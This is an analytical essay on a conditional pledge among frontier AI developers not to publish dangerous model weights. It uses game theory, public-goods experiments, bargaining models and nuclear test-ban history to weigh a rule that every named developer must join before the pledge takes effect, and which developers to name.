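Signing is safe for the nine, but they may not all sign. If A expects somebody to stay out, it gets 0 whether it signs or not. When two developers are both staying out, neither can improve the outcome by signing alone, so nobody joining can be a stable result. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, describe a threshold as replacing a free-riding problem with a coordination problem, and in their experiment coordination often failed.

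Signing may also have a small downside, where the table shows zero. A board has to spend time on the approval, and customers may ask awkward questions. The last developer might join only years later, when A loses much more than 1 from restraint. A could protect itself by keeping the right to withdraw its approval before entry into force, but Russia used that freedom in 2023.

### Barrett's objection to requiring everyone

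Economists have studied participation floors mainly in environmental treaties. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such treaties, so countries must find it in their own interest to join and stay.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a small model to show what this implies for a rule that everyone must join. When *z* countries cooperate, each of them gets −*c* + *dz*, and each of the others gets *bz*. With five countries, *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4, each cooperating country pays 4 and produces a benefit of 3 for every country, including itself. A country that cooperates alone gets −1. If all five cooperate, each gets 11, but if only four do, the fifth gets 12 by staying out.

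Under a rule requiring all five countries to join, the fifth would get 0 by staying out, but only if the other four kept to the rule. They could get 8 each by dropping it and going ahead. The fifth country knows this, so it waits for them to do so. In Barrett's equilibrium only two countries join. They get 2 each and the three free riders get 6 each, for a total of 22, compared with 55 under full cooperation.

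A rule requiring all *N* countries is believable only if the other *N* − 1 would gain nothing by going ahead without the last one. In the model, each of them would gain −*c* + *d*(*N* − 1), which is zero or less only when *N* is no more than 1 + *c*/*d*. With the numbers above, the rule works for two countries but not three. With *c* = 149 and *d* = 1, it works for 150 countries, but each gives up 149 to receive 150. Barrett concludes that large groups of countries can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it.

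Most treaties need far fewer members to enter into force than they eventually have. Barrett suspects that these minimums mostly serve as a "coordination device", by which countries can tell when enough of them have joined to make starting worthwhile, and that they do little to deter free riders.

The ten developers pass Barrett's test as long as premise 1 holds. If J publishes, the other nine each get −1 if they restrain themselves, so they have no reason to go ahead without J, and J has no reason to expect them to. Premise 1 therefore makes the strict list both necessary and believable. If nine careful developers could achieve something worthwhile without J, the list would be harder to justify and J would be less likely to believe they would stick to it.

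Barrett warns against applying the theory carelessly to companies, because courts can enforce a lawful contract between firms. If a member cheated once the pledge was in force, a court could hold it to the pledge. Courts would do less to protect the entry-into-force condition, because nine companies that wanted to drop it could sign a new contract without the tenth.

### Who would vote for a floor

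Almost all environmental treaties have a participation floor, even though a country that hopes to free-ride has reason to oppose one. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, explain this with a three-stage game in which countries agree on the floor before they decide whether to join. They show that self-interested choices can produce a treaty that covers some of the countries and is held together by a binding floor.

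The floor may not need to be set very exactly. In *Creating a good atmosphere*, a paper on the greenhouse effect, Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) found that the best ratification level changes little across a fair range of circumstances. They also found that a large number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects. The first result would help anyone drafting a developers' pledge, since nobody knows the companies' real costs. But the level they studied is a number of countries, so it doesn't help a drafter decide which parties to name.

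McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, analyzed a simpler version of the voting problem and tested it in the laboratory. Six players each start with 10. A player who contributes gives up all 10, and each contribution pays 4.5 to every player. Players vote on the minimum coalition size before they know who will join, so each estimates her chance of having to contribute to a coalition of *s* members at *s*/6. Her expected earnings are 10 + 4.5*s* − 10*s*/6, which rise by about 2.8 with each additional member. Even a purely selfish player should therefore vote to require all six.

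### What happened when people tried it

McEvoy and colleagues had 72 people play for twenty rounds in twelve fixed groups of six. In each round, the group voted on the minimum number of members, and the most popular number became the rule. Players then decided one by one whether to join, and could see how many others had joined or refused. In half of the groups, every contribution was productive, so requiring all six players to join was best for the group. In the other half, contributions beyond the third added no benefit, so a coalition of three was best.

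Where all six players were needed, groups chose the all-six rule in 72 per cent of rounds, and the coalition formed in 95 per cent of those. On average, 4.8 of the six players contributed, and groups earned 87.5 per cent of the maximum. McEvoy and colleagues compare these earnings with those in three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no minimum participation requirement, where groups earned between 22 and 60.5 per cent.

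Where three members were enough, groups adopted the three-member rule 59 times but formed the coalition only 28 times. In the basic version, each member of such a coalition earned 13.5 and each outsider earned 23.5, while everyone earned 10 if no coalition formed. A player who refused to be the third member therefore gave up 3.5 to prevent others from earning more than she did. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked the coalition had voted for the rule earlier in the same round.

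This suggests that a complete list gives a developers' pledge an advantage beyond money, because no developer has to watch a rival profit from the arrangement. But the 95 per cent figure probably overstates how well the rule works, since it covers only rounds in which the group had just chosen that rule.

Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, imposed the rule and got a lower rate. They put 196 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Each contributed token paid 0.4 to each of the four members. Students decided at the same time whether to join an agreement that would commit all their tokens if enough others joined. When all four had to join, the agreement formed in 57 per cent of rounds and the average contribution was 13.6 tokens. When three were enough, it formed in 44 per cent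 and the average was 9.3.

The difference in formation rates was not statistically significant, but the easier rule did not make agreement more likely. It required fewer people, but each person was less willing to join because they could now free-ride. Other groups first tried to get all four members to join and, if that failed, tried for three. They reached agreement in 53 per cent of rounds and contributed 12.4 tokens on average. A failed first attempt seems to have discouraged people, since the second attempt succeeded less often than the three-member rule did on its own.

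Unlike the players in McEvoy's experiment, the students in Gerber and colleagues' study decided without seeing each other's choices, which may explain part of the gap between 57 and 95 per cent. If so, a depositary for a developers' pledge should publish each approval as it arrives.

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, used groups of ten, which matches the number of developers in the example. Each of the 500 students played under one of five arrangements, none with a participation floor. Each student could contribute up to 100, and the group earned most if everyone gave 50.

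| Arrangement | Average members out of ten | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition, everyone gives freely | – | 12.3 |
| Members must give what is best for the members jointly | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Members must give half of that | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Members must give at least the lowest amount that any of them proposes | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| The same, with all ten included | 10 | 22.1 |

With no floor, about a third of the group joined, and contributions were no higher than without a coalition. Halving the obligation did not attract more members, so weakening a pledge may not bring in reluctant developers. Contributions were highest when all ten were included, but Dannenberg and colleagues had assigned them to the coalition and nobody could refuse. The result shows how much full membership raises contributions, but not whether ten independent parties would agree to it.

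The most discouraging results come from *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025), which compared groups of four, eight and twelve, with payments adjusted to keep the incentive to cooperate the same. Players first volunteered for an agreement, then the volunteers voted on it, and a single "no" vote was enough to block it. Groups of four formed an agreement 41 per cent of the time, groups of eight 15 per cent and groups of twelve 11 per cent. Average contributions also fell with group size, from 6.0 out of 10 to 3.2 and then 2.4.

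The vote had to be unanimous only among those who had volunteered, so the rule did not require everyone to join. A complete list would require everyone to volunteer, which happened in 37 per cent of rounds in groups of four, 12 per cent in groups of eight and 2 per cent in groups of twelve. When an agreement covering most of the group failed, people who had stayed out changed their minds in the next round 45 per cent of the time in the smallest groups and 28 per cent in the larger ones. These results do not support Black and colleagues' hope that larger numbers may help a treaty.

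Detemple and Kosfeld's results also bear on premise 3. About a fifth of the players always voted against an agreement that covered at least three quarters of the group but not all of it. Most of the others would accept a few free riders if the alternative was no agreement. If a fifth of people are this strict, the chance that a group of twelve contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93 per cent. The actual share of groups with at least one was 90 per cent.

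These experiments differ greatly from decisions made by companies. In the two German experiments, with groups of four and ten, students earned between ten and thirteen euros on average. The experimenters also enforced every promise automatically. When McEvoy (2008) and three co-authors let members break their commitments and made them pay for enforcement, many did, and contributions fell. But the most important difference for a developers' pledge is that every player in these games, unlike J, stood to gain from full agreement.

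### How much one outside release destroys

Premise 1 is too strong. Publishing a model undoes other developers' restraint only up to that model's level of capability. If J publishes a model weaker than the ones A to I are withholding, their restraint still keeps the stronger capability out of general circulation until J or someone else catches up.

Such a delay can be valuable if people use it to prepare. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has said that developers may need to pace their work to give society "enough time" to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its unreleased models could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. When a closed model finds such flaws first, software makers have time to repair them before an open equivalent appears.

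The same delay may achieve much less for biological weapons. Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone weaponise a pandemic virus, while defence against it would take several years at best.

Suppose that the missing developer in the example is six months behind the other nine and publishes as soon as it catches up. Suppose also that the safety gain of 3 is scaled by the share of their preparation that defenders have finished by then. If they need 36 months to prepare, a six-month delay is worth one sixth of 3, or 0.5.

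| Time defenders need | Value of six months' delay to each developer | Net result for each of the nine | Result for the one that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 months | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 months | 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

A developer with a cost of 1 gets 2 if all ten join. When defenders need 36 months, nine developers would lose by going ahead alone, so the strict list protects them, and the tenth can believe they will wait. When defenders need 12 months, the nine would do better to start without the tenth, and a strict list would leave each of them 0.5 worse off by making them wait. Most developers would still prefer to join, since they would get 2 by joining and 1.5 by staying out while the other nine go ahead.

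In the bottom row, staying out yields 2.25 and joining yields 2, so even a developer with a low cost is tempted to free-ride. A strict list is supposed to remove that temptation. But the other nine would each gain 1.25 by going ahead without it, so the tenth may doubt that they will wait, as in Barrett's model.

The figures are again invented, and preparation probably does not proceed steadily. But they suggest that the case for requiring every named developer to join is strongest for dangers that are slow to defend against, such as biological ones, and weaker where a few months are enough to repair most of the damage. A single pledge covering both kinds of danger might reasonably have a different condition for each.

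The six months are not fixed either. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called distillation, takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei says it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. A closed developer can therefore shorten the delay by selling access to its best model, even if it never publishes weights. The specimen clause does not address this. The time lost would also depend on which developer is missing, as releases such as Kimi K3 show.

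### Developers that give up little by signing

Many frontier developers keep their weights private for commercial reasons, because anyone with the weights could offer the same model more cheaply. Such a company gives up little by pledging not to publish them, except the option of changing its strategy later. It could pledge unconditionally and be no worse off if J kept publishing.

Premise 3 is therefore false, or nearly so, for these developers. If A to F keep their weights private anyway, the assurance in the pledge could change the behaviour only of G, H and I, which might publish and would lose 1 by holding back alone. The condition may still be worth having for their sake, but six of the ten signatures would be very weak evidence about anyone's willingness to make a sacrifice.

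Closed developers might even profit from the pledge, because it would remove free competitors to their most capable products. Amodei says some people have accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business, an accusation he denies. Whatever closed developers' motives are, J's managers would probably notice that most of the companies asking them to join had nothing to give up.

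DeepSeek is a better test of premise 3 because it does publish weights, and it adopted its release policy without waiting for any rival to do the same. So at least one open developer accepted some restraint without requiring it of its competitors. But DeepSeek can change the policy whenever it likes. The policy's tiers are also relative to rivals' releases, which already gives DeepSeek some of the protection that a condition in a joint pledge would provide.

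## Why a list gives every named developer a veto

DeepSeek's policy applies to DeepSeek whatever its rivals do, but any of the ten developers can keep the specimen pledge from taking effect by doing nothing. This veto causes four problems that are easy to confuse. One or more of the ten may fail to join even when each is likely to. A reluctant developer can demand large concessions in return for joining. A developer that expects the pledge to fail can sign it for the credit. And releases continue while everyone waits. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. Meeting J's demands, for example, does not help when another company's board is merely slow.

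### How often all ten join

Suppose each of the ten developers has a 90 per cent chance of joining, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all ten join is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. On average nine join, and exactly nine joining (39 per cent) is slightly more likely than all ten joining. For the pledge to have an even chance of entering into force, each developer would have to be 93.3 per cent likely to join.

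Longer lists are less likely to be completed. If forty-four parties each have a 95 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 per cent. For an even chance, each party would need to be 98.4 per cent likely to join. A list can fall short even if nobody opposes the agreement, since a merger, a new chief executive or a cautious lawyer could account for a party's 5 or 10 per cent chance of not joining.

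But the assumption that developers decide independently is unrealistic, and the result depends heavily on it. If each of ten developers is 90 per cent likely to join, the chance of a full list can be anything from zero to 90 per cent. The chance is 90 per cent if developers stay out only when a shared event, such as a government's objection, keeps out all ten, and zero if exactly one developer is certain to refuse and each is equally likely to be that one.

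If one developer refuses, others probably will too, because rivals wait for one another. Several of the states missing from the test ban appear to be waiting in this way, and AI companies have a similar reason to wait. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), each company can slow its own pace but not the pace of the others. Investors are another shared influence. By one estimate in the same paper, Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The paper is about the pace of development, but sums that large could make several boards wary of any new restriction at the same time.

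Suppose the ten developers are clustered into five pairs of close rivals. Each company is privately willing to join with a probability of 0.9, but joins only if its rival is willing too, so each joins with a probability of 0.81. An outsider who knew only that figure and treated the decisions as independent would put the chance of a full list at 12 per cent. The true chance is still 35 per cent, because a full list needs the same ten willing companies as before. But failures are larger, with average membership falling from 9 to 8.1, because each unwilling company also keeps out its rival.

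The example assumes that each rival can find out whether the other is willing. If each insists that the other deposit its approval first, neither will do so, even when both want the pledge. They could avoid this by depositing their approvals at the same time.

### What J can charge

In the ten-developer example, J loses 2 by joining and the other nine gain 2 each, for a total of 18. J can therefore ask for anything from 2 to 18. If J received less than 2, it would do better to stay out, and if it received more than 18, the nine would do better without a pledge. If J and the nine as a group split the surplus of 16 evenly, J receives 10 and has a net gain of 8, while each of the nine keeps about 0.9.

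Only part of such a payment results from the veto. J gives up a real business, and a payment of 2 makes up for that loss. J can charge more than 2 because the nine cannot start without it.

The other nine have vetoes too. A could in principle demand a payment of 14 from the rest in return for joining, which is the 16 that the other eight gain less the 2 that J needs. But J's threat to stay out is much easier to believe, because J loses nothing if the pledge fails, whereas A would lose its own gain of 2.

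Bargaining gets harder with two such holdouts. Suppose developer I also depends on open releases and has the same costs as J. The remaining eight gain a total of 16. I and J each need at least 2, so either could get as much as 14 if the other accepted only 2. The eight could easily pay 10 to one of them, but if both ask for 10, the total of 20 is more than the eight gain and the pledge fails.

| Developers like J | Gain of the others | Minimum compensation | Surplus left to bargain over |
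|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If five developers are like J, the companies have nothing left to share, though the public outside the ten might still benefit greatly from the pledge.

The timing of payment also matters. Suppose the eight pay 9 to I as soon as it approves. They can't recover that money, and the pledge is still worth 16 to them, so J can ask for up to 16. The eight would then have paid 25 for a pledge worth 16. Foreseeing this, they would refuse to pay I first, and each holdout would want to settle last. If payments instead fall due only when the pledge enters into force, a promise of 9 to I leaves at most 7 for J, and it becomes better to settle early. A pledge that includes compensation should therefore make the payments, like the obligations, conditional on entry into force.

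Holdouts of this kind are common when a buyer must assemble many pieces. Kominers and Weyl's *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* describes the Colombian government's attempts to combine plots of land for housing and infrastructure. Hundreds of owners had to consent, and many demanded a share of the joint gain far out of proportion to their plots.

J need not ask for money. It could ask for a higher release line, so that it could go on publishing most of its models. Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, analyse bodies in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects. They write *x* for how much a proposal demands, on a scale from 0 to 1, and give each party *i* a limit *x̄ᵢ*, the most it will let through. The most demanding proposal that can pass is then

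*x*\* = min{1, min *x̄ᵢ*}.

If nine developers would accept a strictness of 0.8 and J would accept only 0.3, the pledge can be no stricter than 0.3. That limit would be the same if the nine were willing to accept 1. If the nine pay J to agree, they bear the cost themselves, but weakening the release line to get J's agreement harms everyone the pledge was meant to protect.

The ten could start with a weak pledge and tighten it later. Van Elteren and Kleshnina's records from the Antarctic Treaty, whose members also decide by consensus, are somewhat encouraging. In a sample of 366 proposals since 1991, members adopted 80 per cent of revisions to existing arrangements at the meeting where they were submitted, compared with 38 per cent of proposals for new arrangements. But revisions may have passed more often because they required less of members. And if the pledge also required unanimity for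 amendments, J could demand concessions again at each step.

### Why J might exaggerate

So far we have assumed that everyone knows J's cost is 5. In practice, only J knows how much of its revenue and reputation depends on open releases, and it has reason to exaggerate.

Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, show how the incentive to reject an offer depends on the voting rule. In their model, a proposer offers two other players a share of the gains from a reform. Each of the two privately knows whether the status quo is worth a little or a lot to them. If the first offer fails, either the talks collapse or the proposer makes a second and final offer. When both players must agree, a player who votes "no" on the first offer looks hard to satisfy and so gets a better second offer. When only one must agree, a player who votes "no" risks being left out,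 because the proposer can win the other player's vote instead.

This incentive can be strong for J. Suppose the nine think that joining costs J either 2 or 6, and the true figure is 2. They offer 3, which would give J a profit of 1. If J refuses and they conclude that its loss must be 6, they might raise the offer to 7, for a profit of 5. Even with a 30 per cent chance that the talks collapse first, J's expected profit from refusing is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. J does better by refusing as long as the chance of collapse is below 80 per cent. The nine would presumably suspect a bluff and might not raise their offer so far, but they could not rule out that J was telling the truth.

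Treaty negotiators have the same difficulty. Cope and Morrow (2021), in *The Limits of Information Revelation in Multilateral Negotiations*, find that states will reveal how they would trade one issue against another, but not the minimum they need to ratify. Negotiators cannot always tell whether a state needs a concession to ratify or only wants it. J might therefore say truthfully that it cares more about cyber capabilities than biological ones, but hide the lowest payment it would accept.

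Opening J's books would not remove the problem entirely. In Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, everyone knows what the others stand to gain, but players can announce in advance that they will reject anything below a certain share, though these announcements sometimes fail to bind. Under unanimity, the model always has an equilibrium with wasteful delay, which gets worse as the number of players grows. If the rule lets the others go ahead without any one player, the waste disappears because players compete to be included. Miettinen and Vanberg mention the Turkish president's public demands before Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, which needed every member's consent. A chief executive who promised investors never to give up open releases would be using a similar tactic.

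Laboratory evidence supports the general claim that people are harder to satisfy when a decision must be unanimous. In Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), participants rejected offers more often under unanimity than under majority rule, which caused more costly delay.

It is less clear how much the length of the list adds to the problem. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each person privately knows what it is worth to them. They proved under mild conditions that, if those values are independent, the chance of approving a worthwhile proposal falls to zero as the number of people grows. The theorem concerns very large numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how serious the problem would be with ten developers. Miller and Vanberg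 (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found in an experiment that larger groups took longer to agree under both majority and unanimity rule, but that unanimity added no more delay in large groups than in small ones. Shortening the list would probably help, but the experiment suggests that much of the problem would remain even with a short list.

### Signing for the credit

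A developer that dislikes the pledge may still approve it if it thinks another company will stay out. Suppose J receives no payment and would lose 2 if the pledge took effect. If the other nine developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of approving, the pledge takes effect in 39 per cent of cases once J has approved it, so J's expected loss is about 0.8. J gains by approving if the good publicity is worth more than that. If J is sure that developer I will refuse, any good publicity is enough. J is taking a risk if developer I reasons the same way, because both could then approve and be bound.

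Under the specimen clause, a named developer can block the pledge more safely than by refusing to sign it. Developer J's chief executive can sign in public while its board never deposits the approval needed for the pledge to enter into force. Similarly, six of the nine states whose missing ratifications keep the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force have signed it.

Signatures are therefore poor evidence of support. But parties do not always sign when another party's refusal keeps a treaty from taking effect. Pakistan could have signed the test ban knowing that India's refusal would block it, but did not. Either its government saw little value in the credit for signing, or signing would have hurt it politically at home.

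A party can also be insincere by insisting on a strict list because it expects the list to fail. There were suspicions of this kind during the test-ban talks. According to UNIDIR's history, a senior European diplomat called the entry-into-force article "Britain's Revenge". Delegates could not see how India, Israel or Pakistan would seriously threaten Britain by staying out for a while, and some speculated that Britain was getting back at the United States. There was some evidence that Britain's defence ministry was keener on the strict clause than its foreign office. The foreign secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, had opposed a test ban when he ran the defence ministry. Some negotiators also suspected that China opposed a waiver to prolong its testing.

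The evidence against this reading is stronger. China's moratorium began before the treaty opened for signature. Britain had held the same position since January 1994, when nobody knew how the talks would end, and its government relented when Clinton asked. Johnson attributes the strict clause to narrow non-proliferation aims and does not conclude that anyone was trying to wreck the treaty. Britain's ratification in 1998 is weaker evidence, because a state gives up little by ratifying a treaty that seems unlikely to enter into force.

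A developer that demands a complete list might likewise be sincere, and the demand is reasonable if one outside release really would ruin the pledge. Its conduct while it waits is a better guide to its motives than the demand. A company that withholds its own dangerous weights in the meantime is giving something up, as China did when it stopped testing, whereas one that publishes them and blames the missing signature has given up nothing by supporting a strict list.

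### What the wait costs

Even ten willing companies would not all approve on the same day. Suppose that each takes six months on average, with some much faster and some much slower, and that the chance of approval is the same in every month that remains. For *n* independent companies, the average wait for the last one is then

6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) months.

For ten companies this comes to nearly 18 months, three times as long as for one. For forty-four it would be about 26 months.

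Open-weight models improve faster than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index. Its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The longer estimate may be more accurate, since developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

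Suppose open models trail closed ones by four to ten months and the pledge takes 18 months to start. If open developers keep publishing at the current rate, their models will by then match the closed models of months 8 to 14. Models as capable as any that closed developers withheld before those months will already be in circulation. The pledge could still cover later models, but the release line the ten developers agreed at the beginning would be badly out of date, and nobody could withdraw the models published in the meantime.

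The prospect of a pledge might even speed up releases. France and China both tested nuclear weapons during the test-ban negotiations, and India's ambassador complained that they had justified the tests as a way to finish new designs and gather data for computer simulations. A developer that expected the last approval within weeks would have a similar reason to release its strongest model before the pledge took effect.

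While the list is incomplete, J keeps its business and the nine go without the protection they want. Each month of delay therefore puts more pressure on the nine to accept J's demands than on J to reduce them.

### Whether shame would work

A supporter of the list could reply that it at least makes a veto public. Once nine of the ten companies have approved, everyone can see which one is missing, and its customers, staff and government can ask why. If the ten decide independently and each is 90 per cent likely to join, exactly one company is missing in about 60 per cent of the cases where the pledge fails to enter into force.

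But companies can avoid the blame more easily if rivals wait for each other. In the example with five pairs, whenever one company refuses, its rival does too, so each can blame the other. A company can also avoid refusing outright by saying its board is still considering the matter.

Whether refusing brings shame also depends on who is watching. Indian newspapers covered the last weeks of the test-ban talks daily, and the debate in India was over whether the treaty discriminated against the country, so holding out was popular. J's customers use its open models, and they may well admire it for refusing to join a pledge drafted mostly by competitors with closed models.

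If an agreement can take effect without a holdout, its members can make a more practical threat against that holdout, as the Senate's vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention showed. Members of a pledge in force could similarly exclude J from decisions about the tests and the release line, which nobody can do before the pledge takes effect.

The reply about shame is partly right, because publishing the names of the developers whose membership matters probably puts some pressure on them. But a pledge could name them without requiring all of them to join before it takes effect, so this pressure is a reason to name developers but only a weak reason to give them a veto.

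### If J would publish anyway

It may also be unfair to blame the veto for damage J would do under any rule, since a looser pledge among the other nine would not stop J from publishing. The example of the six-month lead showed that this reply holds for capabilities that take years to defend against, but fails where a short delay is useful.

The reply also fails for any developer that would not publish dangerous weights anyway. Suppose J has agreed to join and the only missing company is A, which keeps all its weights private. A looser pledge could take effect without A and lose nothing, because J would be bound and A would not publish. If the pledge needs every listed company to join, A's absence leaves J free to publish. The veto does the most needless harm when it belongs to a company that would have kept its weights private anyway, and naming such companies also makes the list longer.

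### What a dormant pledge can change

A pledge might influence its signatories before it binds them. No signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1996, though the nuclear powers' own moratoria explain much of that.

An agreement already in force can put pressure on a state outside it, as happened to France in the 1970s. The partial test ban of 1963, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, needed only three ratifications to enter into force. France never joined. In 1973, when the treaty had been in force for ten years, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over contamination from its tests. They argued that so many states had accepted the ban that it had become a rule for everyone. France then stopped testing in the atmosphere. The case therefore counts in favour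 of a looser condition for entry into force.

A dormant pledge among companies would have fewer ways to influence its signatories than the test ban, because companies have no equivalent of a state's duty under the Vienna Convention not to defeat a treaty's purpose, unless the pledge itself contains one. It could influence mainly companies like G, H and I, which sometimes publish weights and might be embarrassed to release a dangerous model soon after promising not to, so a signature could tip a close decision. Signing could also give them an excuse, because a company that has signed a joint pledge can say that it is waiting for its rivals instead of adopting a policy of its own, as DeepSeek did.

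## Which developers would have to be named

Each developer named in the Annex can veto entry into force, so the drafters should name only those they could not usefully start without. In the ten-developer example, suppose J stays out and goes on publishing, and a fraction *f* of the safety benefit remains. Each of the other nine then gains 3*f* and loses 1, which is a net gain if *f* is above one third. J belongs on the list only if *f* is below one third.

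The nine might want to name J even when *f* is higher, hoping that J will give way. If *f* is 0.5, each of them gets 0.5 by starting without J and 2 by starting with it, so a threat to wait looks worth making if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of working. But J knows that the nine give up 0.5 each for as long as they wait, so it has reason to doubt the threat, as in Barrett's model.

The one-third figure is the loss from restraint divided by the benefit. A developer that loses 2 would want to start without J only if *f* was above two thirds, while one that loses almost nothing would wait for almost nobody. Developers will therefore disagree about who has to be on the list, and those that lose the most from restraint will want the longest list.

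Most closed developers fail the test, because *f* is 1 for a company that is certain to keep its weights private. If A has a probability *r* of changing its mind and publishing its best model straight away, *f* is on average 1 − *r*, and A belongs on the list only if *r* is more than two-thirds.

### What determines f

In the earlier example of a developer six months behind, the surviving benefit was the delay before it published, divided by the time defenders need. By that measure, J belongs on the list if the delay is less than a third of the time defenders need.

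The delay is the time J takes to match the closed developers plus any time it then waits before publishing. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, hardly waits. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed a similar timetable. In late October, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) noted that Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reported their release on 5 November. A wait of less than two weeks barely affects *f*, so the gap in capability matters far more.

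Estimates of that gap range from four to ten months. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives roughly six months as the consensus in Silicon Valley.

| How far J trails the closed developers | J belongs on the list if defenders need more than |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 18 months |
| 10 months | 30 months |

Under any of these estimates, the best open developers belong on the list if defence against a biological danger takes three years, but not if software makers can repair most of the damage from a cyber capability within a year.

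The list also has to name every developer that could publish within a third of the time defenders need. Suppose defenders need 36 months, J is six months behind the frontier, and another open developer, K, is eight months behind. If the list named J but not K, the pledge could come into force and still leave every member worse off, because K would publish after eight months and each member would get 3 × 8/36 − 1 = −0.33. In this example, the list has to include every developer within twelve months of the frontier.

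The drafters should test each developer on the assumption that all the others have joined. Otherwise J and K could each truthfully argue that its own restraint would achieve little because the other would publish anyway, and neither would be on the list.

Fewer companies could publish than the number of models suggests. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An annex could not name everyone who made these derivatives, but it would not need to, because they started from weights that Alibaba had already published. The companies that matter are those able to train a strong model of their own, and their number is falling in China. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe a trade-fair floor in Shanghai with far fewer models than the year before, when there were more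 than 100.

One could object that these models are too large for most people to misuse. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Webster points out that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A senior engineer at Z.ai, another Chinese open-weight developer, told Cheung and Wang that publishing such weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China's national security with them.

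The test is quite sensitive to this objection. With a six-month gap and a 36-month defence, *f* is one sixth. If more than a fifth of the danger came from people who could not run the model, *f* would rise above one third and J would drop off the list. The real discount is hard to estimate. Users who can't afford the hardware can rent a published model from a hosting company, although the host may be able to watch what they do. One well-funded group might also be enough to produce a biological weapon.

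A model's general capability can also be a poor guide to its dangerous capabilities. Kimi K3 beat every rival on a leaderboard for one type of coding, but Webster cites an analysis by the US and British governments that rated the offensive cyber capabilities of recent Chinese models well below those of the top American ones. The same analysis found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. According to Maier, Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot did so by cutting hacking data. If the reduction survives further training by outsiders, Moonshot might, with the same model, pass the one-third test for biology and fail it for cyberattacks.

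### Names, criteria and dates

The drafters could list by name the companies that meet the criteria. Everyone would know which companies had a veto, and the depositary would have nothing to measure. But the drafters would have to defend the list to companies that might not want to be on it, which can go badly, as it did in the test-ban talks.

A criterion could identify the developers without naming them. In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed one for a different purpose, export controls on AI technologies. An account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV described the thresholds for large models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) lists them as training compute above 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten.

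Outsiders can count a model's parameters once they have downloaded it, but by then it is too late to withhold the weights. A company could also stay under a parameter threshold by building a smaller model that was just as dangerous. Developers know their training compute before release, but outsiders can seldom check it, and a compute threshold would miss some companies that rely on distillation. A top-ten ranking comes closest to the one-third test because it measures how near a model is to the frontier, but which developers qualify depends on the ranking used. Chatham House reports that Kimi K3 was in the top three on the Vals Index, behind two of Anthropic's models. A ranking by biological or cyber capability might look quite different.

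A criterion that applies continuously also gives a veto to each new company that meets it. On the last section's assumptions, the average wait for ten approvals is nearly 18 months. If one more developer meets the criterion every six months on average, the average wait until every required developer has approved rises to about 25 months. A company could even meet the criterion in the week the tenth approval was due.

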